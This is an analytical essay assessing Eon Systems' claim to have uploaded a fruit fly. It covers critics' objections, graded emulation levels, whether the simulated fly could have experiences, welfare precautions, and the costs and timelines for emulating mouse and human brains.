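The critics' argument has several premises, and they do not all carry the same weight.

The simulated fly has only a handful of behaviors, which rules out a complete upload, but Eon could add more without changing its method.

The leg movements come from borrowed controllers, which also stand in for the nerve cord. Because the nerve cord is part of the nervous system, "uploaded animal" is harder to defend than "emulated brain". Borrowing only the body would not be disqualifying. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that an emulation needs only the brain and some parts of the body, and Carboncopies accepts that some replacements may be reasonable.

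The simulated fly cannot learn. The original fly would have been changed by her experiences, so a simulation that forms no lasting memories stops being a continuation of her fairly soon. This could be fixed in principle, since Asis and others have added learning rules to similar models.

The simulation's parts come from several animals, and the visual model doesn't describe any individual's visual system, since its builders used a template based on many copies of the same circuit. An upload has to be of a particular fly, and the only candidate here is the female whose brain the Janelia team sliced.

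Nobody has compared the virtual fly with the female fly whose brain was mapped. Eon has reported no recordings of her behavior or brain activity, and she died before her brain was imaged. So even if the virtual fly shared her habits, nobody could tell. This premise and the one before it are the most damaging, because more behaviors and better controllers would not answer them. To show that it had uploaded an individual, a team would have to record from the animal first and map its brain afterward. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes data on both structure and activity from the same individual as exceptionally rare.

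### Andregg's levels

When Hart asked Andregg about the experts' criticism, he stood by the claim but qualified it. "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept," he said. He described different levels of upload, admitted that nobody yet knows how much biology is needed, and said much work remained to reach the level people might want for themselves. He had earlier compared the fly to a minimum viable product, the stripped-down first version a startup releases to test its idea.

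Zeleznikow-Johnston replies that this standard would include too many models. If a model with some real wiring in it counts as a partial upload, then the 2024 brain model was already one before Eon used it. So was the visual model, and so is any brain model that uses anatomical data. Eon could answer that the body makes the difference. But the body contains nothing from the fly whose brain was mapped, so it would be odd if adding it turned a model of that fly into an upload.

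Still, the rejoinder does not show that uploading must be all or nothing. A small, blurry thumbnail is an incomplete copy of a photograph, but people can still call it uploaded because everything in it came from the original. Eon's fly, by contrast, takes its wiring from one individual and most of the rest from elsewhere.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a graded scale with a lowest level, which Andregg's reply lacks. They wrote the scale mainly with humans in mind, but most of it also applies to a fly.

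| Level | What it requires | Eon's fly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A complete scan and a database of the brain's parts | Mostly met by the FlyWire map |
| 3: functional emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as a waking or sleeping state | Doubtful, since the model is silent without input |
| 4: species-generic emulation | The species' full range of behavior and learning | Not met |
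| 5: individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's | Not tested |
| 6 | The original's social role, mind or personal identity | Not tested |

Sandberg and Bostrom say that levels 1 and 2 are not yet emulation. They call models of subsystems "partial brain emulation", and the feeding circuit might one day qualify. An individual emulation begins only at level 5. Andregg is right that there are levels, but on this scale the fly has not reached the ones that the word "upload" suggests. In his post of 8 March, he wrote "a real uploaded animal" and did not mention levels.

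### What Eon got right, and the charge of hype

Connecting the brain model to a body and getting several behaviors in one run took real engineering. Other groups have since built similar systems and found it difficult to connect the two. Zeleznikow-Johnston writes that no fly neuroscientist would have objected if Eon had announced only a closed loop between brain and body models built on the fly's wiring.

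Eon Systems also deserves credit for its technical post, where it names the research behind each component and discloses most of the weaknesses that critics later raised. It calls the fly a "research platform and a demonstration platform", which is fair. One use it suggests is predicting what particular descending neurons do. Eon has not yet reported a result, but the idea is sound, since Pugliese and colleagues did this successfully for DNb08.

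A model can be useful in this way without being an upload, or even very accurate. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, compares brain models to aircraft simulations, which help engineers decide what to test but have not replaced wind tunnels. Schons also thinks no existing brain model is fully accurate biologically, so a ban on imperfect models would leave the field with none.

The attention could also bring recruits and money to a small field. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston has some sympathy for Eon on this point, since a careful post alone might have reached only a few hundred neuroscientists, and startups need investors.

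The critics worry that if a modest demonstration is called an "upload", funders and the public will find it harder to recognise a real one, and money may go to whoever makes the boldest claims. Carboncopies compares the episode to the 1989 cold fusion announcement, which left a lasting stigma on its field. Neither critic offers evidence that the fly has so far reduced funding for brain research or trust in it, and one viral video is a much smaller affair than cold fusion. The episode has already done some harm, though, because many people were told something false about how far neuroscience has got.

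That harm was avoidable. The video would have been just as striking with an accurate caption, though it might well have reached fewer people. The technical post was open, but it does not make up for the announcement, because it reached a smaller audience and did not correct Andregg. The charge of hype is therefore fair to the announcement but mostly unfair to the engineering and the people who wrote the post.

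### How to grade an emulation

As of early December 2026, Eon does not appear to have published the fidelity framework it promised in March for the "medium-term future". Such a framework could settle the dispute over levels, at least for Eon's own claims, by defining in advance what each level requires.

The field has no agreed standard yet, but several groups have proposed criteria. Schons's criteria for a "biologically faithful" emulation are much stricter than the five minimum requirements above. The emulation would need neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. Of these, Eon's fly has only the virtual body.

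Lists like this one measure what a model contains, while other proposals measure how well it works. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), which Nayebi co-wrote, proposes that a model should match an animal's behavior and internal activity about as closely as another animal does. This standard would suit flies well because biologists can find the same neuron in different individuals and measure how much its activity varies.

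*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) adds a test of cause and effect. It proposes checking whether a model forecasts brain activity, recovers the dynamics that produce the activity, and predicts the response to interventions that were not used to build it. The paper demonstrates this on simulated data, not flies. The 2024 brain model has an uneven record by these criteria. Shiu and colleagues tested its predictions about switching many neurons on and off, and the predictions were often correct, but nobody has shown that the model can forecast activity across a fly's brain.

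Researchers cannot yet check most of the neurons that Carboncopies wants checked, because they have no recordings of them for comparison. Schons estimated in 2025 that recordings with single-cell resolution covered about 1% of a fruit fly's neurons, compared with roughly 80% in larval zebrafish.

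## Whether the simulated fly could have experiences

When Andregg announced the virtual fly on 8 March, he wrote, "We don't know what its experience is — nobody does." He added that Eon took the possibility seriously and was working to give the fly "a rich environment, not just a test box". He also wrote that people who build this technology have to care about the beings they create.

Andregg soon became more definite, telling The Verge that Eon's researchers and their academic collaborators, whom the article doesn't name, think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense, it can smell, see, taste, etc."

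That list of senses is poor evidence of consciousness. A smoke detector responds to smoke but presumably doesn't experience the smell. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, avoids the word "sentience" in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* partly because some people use it to mean only this kind of responsiveness. The list also overstates the fly's senses, since vision barely affects its behavior and it finds food by taste, not smell. Eon Systems did not mention consciousness or the promised environment in its technical post.

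A better argument for taking the possibility seriously has three premises:

1. Living fruit flies may have experiences.
2. Whether an animal has experiences depends on what its nervous system computes, and not on what it is made of.
3. The simulation performs the relevant computations.

If all three premises are true, the simulated fly may have experiences too. The argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, which for Eon's fly is the third.

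### Do living flies feel anything?

Many entomologists used to doubt that insects could have experiences, because insects often carry on as normal after terrible injuries. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024), a book about how to treat beings that may or may not have feelings, cites reports of a locust that kept eating while a mantis ate it, and of insects that pressed a crushed foot to the ground as hard as ever. V. B. Wigglesworth reported that insects do not flinch when someone cuts their outer layer, but he still thought that heat could hurt them. Birch adds that clusters of neurons in the body might handle injuries locally while the brain feels other things, such as frustration or reward.

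More recent experiments have made feelings in insects look more likely. Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees sugar solutions on heated pads, and the bees accepted hotter pads when they expected a sweeter solution. This suggests that the bee's brain weighs a benefit against a risk before the bee acts.

Several groups have found judgement biases in bees and fruit flies. To test for these, experimenters teach an animal that one cue means reward and another means punishment, then show it something in between. A stressed animal may treat the ambiguous cue as a sign of punishment, much as an anxious person might. Researchers often take this bias as a sign of mood in mammals and birds. Grover and colleagues also showed in 2022 that a fruit fly can link a visual cue to an event that comes after a gap, and that a distraction during the gap disrupts the learning. In people, this kind of learning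 may require awareness of the cue.

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, does a similar job to the vertebrate midbrain. It combines information from the senses with information about the animal's movements and needs to help the animal choose what to do next. On some theories, a system like this is enough for feelings such as pleasure and discomfort. Every adult insect has a central complex, so the argument applies to far more species than the few that researchers have tested.

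None of this proves that flies feel anything. An animal might show a judgement bias with no conscious mood behind it, and people can briefly remember information that they never consciously saw. Birch accepts this and claims only that fruit flies are "sentience candidates", meaning that there is a realistic possibility of sentience, which it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to design sensible precautions. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of Birch's book and two others, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) agree that scientists increasingly take insect sentience seriously. The first premise is therefore reasonable, as long as it is worded with "may".

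### Would the right computation be enough?

The second premise is a form of computational functionalism, the view that anything that performs the right computations has the experiences that go with them. If this view is true, a fly's brain and a computer program could in principle have the same experiences.

Seth rejects this view. In a prize-winning essay, summarized in the Digital Minds Newsletter issue *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, he argues that consciousness belongs to living systems and not to computation. He has also compared believing that a simulation is conscious to watching a simulated rainstorm and concluding that the computer must be wet inside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made a similar objection when Wright asked about Eon, calling it "a category error" to infer experience from a simulation of something conscious.

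The comparison to a simulated rainstorm, which makes nothing wet, assumes what it needs to prove, that experience is like wetness. Experience could instead be like addition, which a simulated pocket calculator really does perform. The two sides disagree about which it is more like, and no experiment has settled the question.

Birch thinks that both views are reasonable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that an animal was more likely to be sentient than a software emulation of its brain, but that the emulation could still be a candidate for sentience. That seems right, since the animal could be sentient on either view and the emulation on only one.

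According to Wright, Eon believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious, because reproducing every firing of every neuron would also reproduce the feelings. Even if that is true, it does not show that the simulated fly has experiences, because the simulation is far from reproducing every firing of the original fly's neurons.

### What the simulation leaves out

Functionalists disagree about how much detail matters. On the strictest version, a simulation has to reproduce even the computations inside each neuron. Birch gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which steers toward a smell using a single neuron. One part of that neuron tracks the position of the worm's head, another tracks the strength of the smell, and the neuron combines the two. Eon's brain model could not reproduce this because its neurons have no parts, so the third premise is false on the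 strictest version.

A looser version requires only the right general kind of computation. This is more favorable to Eon, because the brain model includes the neurons of the central complex, which the FlyWire map covers. But Barron and Klein's argument is about what the central complex does, so the modeled neurons would also have to combine sensory information with the body's needs and give each need a value. Eon's fly has no hunger to take into account, and nobody has shown that the model's central complex evaluates anything.

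The feeding response does not seem to require the model to weigh up different inputs, since even strong sugar input activates only a tiny share of its neurons. The model stops feeding when it detects something bitter, which is a little like the bees' trade-off between heat and sugar. But the bees chose between pads in advance, while the model only reacts to tastes that are already present. Birch discounts a similar case in *C. elegans*. A hungry worm will cross a dry surface to reach food, but probably because hunger reduces its sensitivity to dryness through a single connection, without the worm weighing anything up.

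The philosopher Tom McClelland would grant at most that Eon copied some of the fly's mind. Even then, the copied part may not feel anything. Human brains do a lot unconsciously, including much of the work of walking and keeping balance. Someone who accepts McClelland's generous reading would still have to show that experience depends on the copied part.

Birch's objection to the phrase "uploaded animal" is about the parts of the animal other than the brain, so it doesn't rule out sentience in an emulated brain.

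Mineault is much less cautious. In September 2026, after someone on Reddit suggested that people were torturing the virtual flies, he wrote that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He is probably right about the current ones, given the gaps in the wiring map and in most of the demonstrations he checked. But those gaps only make experience less likely. They don't rule it out, because scientists do not agree on what consciousness requires.

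### Why the video is poor evidence

Lifelike movement is weak evidence that the simulated fly has experiences, because virtual flies can walk convincingly with no brain model, or with a worm's wiring. A viewer who sees the fly stop to clean its antennae may well feel that it has experiences anyway.

Birch describes a related problem with chatbots, which he calls gaming. A chatbot has learned from so much human writing that it can sound like a person with feelings whether or not it has any. Eon's fly has a simpler version of the problem. Its controllers imitate real flies, so its movements would resemble a fly's even if nothing in the simulation felt anything.

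Birch contrasts this with simulated creatures that evolve by themselves. If they began to tend their wounds and avoid places where they had been hurt, without any contact with real insects, he would take the behavior seriously because they could not have copied it.

The video is equally weak evidence against experience, since a brain model that did feel something could still be driving a clumsy body. Researchers would learn more by examining the model's neural activity, which is easier to record than a living fly's because the computer can track every neuron. Bruno van Swinderen of the University of Queensland has monitored electrical activity in the brains of living flies in virtual reality to find out whether they are aware of their surroundings. Researchers could look for similar activity in a simulated fly.

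They could also use Birch's test for emulated animals. He argues that a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect should count as a sentience candidate if it shows the same behavior that made the living insect a candidate. He accepts that sentience might depend on smaller details that do not affect behavior, but thinks we should not risk assuming so.

Eon's fly does not meet this condition. Real fruit flies became candidates for having experiences because of abilities other than walking, grooming and eating. Eon's fly could not take a judgement bias test, because it cannot learn what the cues mean, and it could not learn to link two events separated by a gap in time. It would fail for the same reasons even if its brain model drove every joint in its body.

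### What precaution would ask of developers

Eon needs to take few precautions at present, but it would need to take more as the models improve. Features such as hunger, learning and working memory would make a simulated fly more useful to science, but they would also bring it closer to passing Birch's test. A developer who adds them should therefore test for sentience as well as accuracy, and publish the results even if they are awkward.

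Birch wants the rules to be ready before they are needed, because technology changes faster than law. He proposes licences for companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating a sentience candidate, on the condition that they follow a code of practice. He suggests the code might require them to justify the work to an independent panel, disclose how many possible candidates they are creating, and immediately publish any behavior that would count as a marker of sentience in an animal. Britain already regulates animal experiments in a similar way, and its review panels keep commercial details confidential. Eon's announcements in March described no outside review of this kind.

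The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes much further, calling for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. Birch thinks the idea deserves debate, but points out that the ban's scope would be hard to define. A ban on all attempts at neuron-by-neuron emulation of a sentience candidate's brain would stop work like Eon's whether or not the simulated fly felt anything.

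Birch told 80,000 Hours that banning brain emulation would be a mistake, because emulations might one day replace experiments on living animals, which are more likely to suffer. A good simulated fly could spare many real ones, but a program is easy to copy, so if an emulation did suffer, careless researchers could quickly multiply the suffering.

Licences for companies would not reach hobbyists. Birch warned in 2024 that emulated animals could become "playthings of their creators", and two years later people were making virtual flies play video games. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, counted hundreds of such projects and felt uneasy about them, although Webb thought the simulated flies were unlikely to be sentient and did not want the experiments to stop. Webb also noticed that one project requires users to supply their own copy of Super Mario 64, so the fly has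 weaker rights over its wiring than Nintendo has over Mario.

Andregg means well in promising a rich environment, but such an environment would do little for the present fly, which has few senses and remembers nothing. Deciding which experiments need a good reason would be more useful. The simulated punishment in Asis's learning experiment, for example, gives little cause for concern, but an independent panel should review any plan to repeat it on a model that could get hungry, remember, and weigh risks against rewards.

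## The plan to go from fly to mouse to human

Eon next aims to simulate a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, and eventually a human brain, which has about 86 billion. Both require a far larger wiring map than anyone has made, a way to find out how the mapped neurons behave, and computers that can run the resulting model, which are the easiest of the three to obtain.

### Dates and money

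In July 2025 Eon Systems advertised for someone to stain and process brain tissue. The job notice, *Neural Tissue Processing Scientist* (2025), gave the company's first goal as a "fully emulated digital twin of a mouse within the next two years", which would mean by July 2027. In March 2026 The Decoder and Wright both reported that Eon planned to do it within two years, which would put the deadline eight months later, in March 2028.

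In an interview on 9 March 2026, Wissner-Gross put human uploading 5 to 10 years away, or between 2031 and 2036, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Andregg, asked about the timeline for modeling a whole human brain, replied that it depended on funding. He called the scanning and image processing "a known engineering problem" and said that the biggest uncertainty was how to model the neurons.

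Eon and its investors appear to have announced only one funding round, a $3.5 million seed round led by Protocol Labs and joined by Untapped Ventures. According to TBPN Digest, the company was starting to raise more in March 2026. By early December it does not seem to have announced a new round, a scanned mouse brain or a mouse simulation. But the job notice describes staining whole mammalian brains in sections, and *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation* (Nemitz, 2026) reports that Eon is collecting both wiring data and recordings of neural activity.

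Eon has not published a definition of a "fully emulated" mouse. If it uses the standard it applied to the fly, a simplified brain model in a virtual body developed by others might qualify. That would be much easier to deliver by 2028 than what most researchers mean by an emulation.

### How much bigger a mouse is

The 2024 fly model has about 125,000 neurons. A mouse brain has 560 times as many and a human brain about 690,000 times as many. The difference in volume, which determines how much tissue microscopes have to scan, is much larger. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a mouse brain has about 10,000 times the volume of a fly's, and a human brain about 30 million times.

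| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 125,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | about 450 mm³ | about 1.2 million mm³ |
| Images at 10-nanometer resolution, uncompressed | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |
| Cost of a map at $100 per neuron | $12.5 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the $100 in the last row as the approximate cost per neuron of recent maps of larval zebrafish. The first worm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, so the price has fallen about 165-fold since then.

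Even so, $7 billion may be too low for a mouse. Mouse neurons are much larger than fly neurons and have more branches, so finding the software's tracing errors takes longer. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that this proofreading takes 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, and costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. At that price, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion.

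A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, gave a lower total, with $200 to $300 million for imaging and $7 to $21 billion for proofreading, or $100 to $300 of proofreading per neuron. Part of the difference may be that about three quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are small and should be quicker to check. In both estimates, nearly all the money pays for people to correct the software's errors.

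Schons calculates that for a map to cost about $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. The mouse target is close. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that learned what a plausible neuron looks like from thousands of human-checked examples, so it can reject many bad joins that people used to have to find. It cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's proofreading bill would drop to between $90 and $260 million. With imaging, the total would be roughly $300 to $560 million, or $4 to $8 per neuron.

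The human target is much further off because it requires costs to fall from $100 to one cent. That 10,000-fold drop is about 60 times as large as the drop since 1986. By simple extrapolation, Schons expects the first human map to cost around $100 billion even with automated proofreading.

At $100 per neuron, Eon's $3.5 million seed round would pay for 35,000 neurons, a quarter of a fly brain. A seed round is only meant to get a company started, but no plausible fall in prices would make this one enough for a mouse brain.

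### Electron microscopes or swollen brains

The fly maps came from electron microscopes, which can show the finest branches of a neuron but are slow and expensive. Wellcome's estimate for a mouse is based on 20 of these microscopes running continuously for about five years. Eon instead wants to use expansion microscopy, which enlarges the tissue so that the details are visible under an ordinary light microscope.

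A light microscope cannot distinguish two points less than about 200 nanometers apart, and many of the structures in a wiring map are 10 or 20 times smaller. In expansion microscopy, researchers fill preserved tissue with a chemical that sets into a gel, similar to the absorbent material in diapers, and anchor the tissue's proteins to it. They then soften the tissue and add water, which makes the gel swell evenly in all directions and pull the proteins apart. A tenfold expansion moves two points from 20 nanometers apart to 200, far enough for the microscope to distinguish them.

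Tavakoli and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is good enough to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, they expanded the tissue about 16-fold in each direction, which gave a resolution of about 20 nanometers across and 50 in depth. They imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in 6.5 hours.

A whole mouse brain contains about 450,000 such blocks, so one microscope working at that speed would need about 330 years. The swelling also makes the brain awkward to handle. Expanding it 16-fold in each direction increases its volume about 4,100-fold, so a brain small enough to fit in a teaspoon would fill nearly two liters. This is one reason to cut it into sections first, as Eon's job notice describes.

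Faster microscopes exist. Glaser and colleagues imaged entire mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per color with a system that costs at most about $250,000. It collected data about 56 times as fast as Tavakoli's, but its resolution was far too coarse for a wiring map. At that speed and with Tavakoli's level of detail, one microscope would need about six years for one color, and three would need two years. So Eon's imaging schedule isn't absurd, provided that somebody combines that speed and detail soon.

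Expansion also lets researchers attach colored labels to particular proteins, whereas electron microscope images are gray. This matters for simulation because labels for receptors could show, for instance, which glutamate synapses excite and which inhibit.

Labels can also help with tracing. The nonprofit E11 Bio (2024) gives neurons random combinations of protein tags, so that each cell has a kind of barcode and software can recognize it on both sides of a gap. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. That is about one for every 267 neurons in a mouse brain, so the software must also use a neuron's position. Twenty-seven tags would give 134 million combinations. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single color.

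Storage is a problem with any microscope. A mouse brain imaged at 10 nanometers would fill about 1,000 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), or 64 petabytes at 25 nanometers. Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, which looks like a draft of a new company home page, mentions a 3-petabyte storage array. Compression would help a good deal, since one program has shrunk electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing.

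### One cubic millimeter

MICrONS, a project that mapped a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, is the best guide to the difficulty. The American government started the $100 million project in 2016, according to Zimmer (2025). The team first recorded from about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then cut up and imaged the same piece of brain. Princeton University (2025), one of the institutions involved, says the work took nine years to reach publication.

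The block contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's whole brain has, and software found 523 million synapses in it, four times as many as in the fly. The resulting map covers only part of the mouse's visual system and about 0.2% of its brain, though Wright describes it as a map of the whole visual system. By January 2025, people had proofread only about 1,700 of the block's axons, the long branches that carry a neuron's output.

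MICrONS had to invent many of its methods, so its nine years can't simply be multiplied by 450 to estimate how long a whole mouse brain would take. But the next maps will still be small. The American program BRAIN CONNECTS is paying for maps of up to 10 cubic millimeters, 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. The program eventually aims to map the entire mouse brain, as the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* explains, and according to Schons it is supposed to have the infrastructure for that by 2033.

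In September 2026, the male fly map, with a little over 166,000 neurons, was still the largest map of any brain by neuron count, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. A mouse has about 420 times as many neurons.

### Recording what the neurons do

Modelers need recordings from living animals to set the values that a wiring map leaves out and to check the finished model. The mouse differs most from smaller animals in this recording step.

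Nobody has recorded from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The highest share so far is about 80%, in the larval zebrafish, which is transparent. In mice, the most anyone has recorded at once is about a million neurons, or about 1.4% of the brain, at two images per second. To catch individual spikes, researchers would want something like 200 measurements per second from every neuron. For the whole mouse brain, that would be 14 billion measurements per second, which is 7,000 times the current record of 2 million.

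Better microscopes alone will not close the gap, because brain tissue scatters light. Optical methods that distinguish individual cells work only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimeters, and much of a mouse's brain lies deeper. Electrodes can reach the deeper parts and record every spike, but only from a few thousand neurons at a time, and they damage the tissue they pass through. In a freely moving mouse, the number drops to about a thousand.

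Researchers have even fewer ways to record neurons in people. The genetic changes that make neurons glow when they fire are not acceptable in a human brain, so researchers use electrodes during surgery or in patients with implants. One study recorded up to about 100 individual neurons at once with a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats the mouse as a turning point. Researchers can hope to measure nearly everything in a fly or a fish, but in a mouse they will have to predict most of the brain's activity from its structure, using rules they have worked out in smaller animals.

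### Running the model

Computing is a smaller obstacle. Simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would take about 0.1 petaflops (100 trillion calculations per second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, by the report's estimate. A single modern graphics chip can calculate that fast, but even the one with the most memory has only 0.288 terabytes, so the model would have to be split among several. Schons assumes 50 to 100 times as much calculation and arrives at about 20 chips. A startup could afford the hardware under either estimate.

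A human model would need about 20,000 chips. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has already run a human-sized model, with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, mostly because of delays in communication between chips. Nobody considers the result an emulated person, because the team had no wiring map of a human brain and estimated the connections from MRI scans, in which the smallest visible unit contains many neurons. Human-sized simulations are therefore possible now, but they are of little use for emulating a person without the biological data.

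### "Scale, not of kind"

In the essay that accompanied the fly video, Wissner-Gross wrote that "the question for the mouse becomes one of scale, not of kind", because a fly brain could now close the loop between sensing and moving in simulation. Clark quoted the line the next morning.

This argument starts weakly because Eon's fly is not yet a good emulation of a fly. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, many fly neuroscientists thought uploading even a fly was probably decades away. Eon Systems itself expects that reproducing a fly's full range of behavior will take more than a wiring map. If so, a larger wiring map will not be enough for the mouse either.

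Wissner-Gross could still be right about the next step, even if the first one is unfinished. The methods that eventually produce a good fly simulation may also produce a good mouse simulation once there is funding for more microscopes. That depends on what else changes between small brains and large ones. The oldest evidence on this comes from an animal much simpler than a fly.

### Forty years with the worm

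The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, could not handle the task, so they traced the neurons by hand with colored pens on printed photographs. They also had to combine pieces from several worms.

The worm's wiring has been known for a long time, but attempts to emulate the animal have fallen short, which suggests that wiring isn't nearly enough. A 2005 project called Virtual C. elegans simulated the worm's movement but had to use machine learning to fill in unmeasured values. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from the channels that let electric current into its cells up to its crawling body. Its long-time leader, Stephen Larson, is now one of Eon's advisors. OpenWorm's worm can crawl, but the project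 lacked measurements for most of the channels and had to borrow values from other species. In the version the team described in 2018, signals went from the neurons to the body but not back.

BAAIWorm, from 2024, did close that loop. Its simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag toward an attractive chemical. The model simulates 136 neurons in detail, and a program adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated worm does not learn, and it reproduces only one of the real worm's many kinds of behavior.

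Schons calls the lack of a worm emulation a common objection to brain emulation, and answers that worms are hard to record from. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into loops that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings cover about half the neurons of a worm held still and less than a third of those in a worm that can move. On this view, researchers have a map of the worm's neurons but not enough recordings, and emulation might work better in a bigger animal that is easier to record from.

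That is a fair defense of brain emulation in general, but it doesn't help Wissner-Gross much, because a mouse is far harder to record from completely than a worm.

Randi and colleagues found more direct evidence that the worm's map leaves things out. They used light to activate neurons one by one and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread outside synapses. These include neuropeptides, which the fly model also lacks.

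The fly results are more encouraging. Simple spiking neurons and a wiring map predicted a good deal about feeding and grooming, although the fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm. This kind of model suits the worm badly because most of its neurons do not fire spikes. Mouse neurons do, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of many types, especially in the cortex. In this respect, the mouse may be easier to model than the worm.

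### What changes in a mouse

Two other differences between fly and mouse are harder to overcome with money. One is learning. The 2024 fly model and Eon's steering both rely on neurons that biologists can find in every fly and whose functions they already knew. The mouse cortex has few such neurons. It has many neurons of each type, and what a given cell does depends on the mouse's experience. Researchers who found a cortical neuron for turning left in one mouse could rarely find its counterpart in another. The brainstem and spinal cord, which control much of walking, are more alike from mouse to mouse.

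A fixed map would also model a mouse less well than a fly, because a mouse learns its way around, learns to recognize other mice and changes its habits when its surroundings change. A simulated mouse would need rules for how synapses change, and those rules would have to come from experiments.

The other difference is in how a model can be checked. Researchers can't yet infer a neuron's behavior from its structure, and to learn how, they need animals in which they have measured both. The few such animals include the MICrONS mouse and a larval zebrafish in which a team at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded some 70,000 neurons before imaging the same brain. The zebrafish project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and in early 2026 Schons was still waiting for the finished map.

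If such data reveal reliable rules in a fish, those rules might not carry over to a mouse. MICrONS makes it possible to test them on small pieces of mouse brain, but researchers couldn't test them on the whole brain at once. A modeler with whole-brain data from a fish could notice errors in unexpected regions of the simulation, while similar errors in a mouse simulation might never be found. This is the best reason to say that the mouse differs in kind.

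### The case that scale is most of it

Mapping costs are falling quickly, and the steps are the same for a fly and a mouse: preserve the brain, image it, trace the neurons, and correct the errors. Wissner-Gross is right about the wiring. Carboncopies also describes progress in mapping structure as extraordinary, but activity in living brains remains difficult to record.

Andregg argues that function may be easier to predict from structure than skeptics fear, because the fly results show how much information is in the architecture rather than in the details of each neuron. The evidence on the fly's feeding circuit partly supports him. Expansion microscopy could make these predictions more accurate by showing which receptors each synapse has. Schons thinks that predicting activity from structure and molecular labels is the most likely way forward for large brains, but also calls the idea speculative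 and surprisingly underexplored.

Large networks may also forgive mistakes. Suppose that a model gets the strength of every synapse wrong by a random amount, typically 50%. A neuron adds up its inputs, and errors that are too high partly cancel errors that are too low. For *N* equal, independent inputs, the typical error in the total is

50% / √N

With 100 synapses, the error is 5%. The MICrONS block has about 4,400 detected synapses per neuron, which would bring the error down to about 0.75%. Living brains seem to tolerate some variation too. In worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between animals, yet the worms still behave much alike.

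But many errors in brain models are systematic. If a modeler makes every inhibitory synapse too weak, the errors add up instead of canceling, however many synapses the model has. In the fly model, 44 wrongly modeled neurons were enough to make almost all odors look alike. Excitation and inhibition also largely cancel out in the cortex, so a small error in either can be large relative to the difference between them. Making a simulation larger reduces the effect of noise in the map but doesn't correct wrong assumptions about biology, which are the critics' concern.

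### How soon

Schons, who has spent more time on the costs and dates than most people in the field, expects a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish, in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These are rough guesses, and Schons allows for costs ten times as high and for delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human.

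| | Eon or Wissner-Gross | Schons |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | Announced in March 2026 | About 2029 to 2034 |
| Mouse | July 2027, later March 2028 | 2030s, perhaps ten years later |
| Human | 2031 to 2036 | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later |

Some of the gap between the columns comes from different standards, as the first row shows, and some probably comes from different expectations of AI. Wissner-Gross thinks AI is already improving itself, and criticizes startups that bet against its growth. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the work enormously but not all of it, because people still have to stain, swell and image real tissue, and the chemistry can't be rushed.

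That is convincing for the laboratory steps, but less so for tracing, proofreading and fitting the models, which are software problems. Proofreading has been the most expensive step. Very capable AI could plausibly bring a complete mouse map forward by years. It could not supply recordings that nobody has made, though it might extract more information from existing ones.

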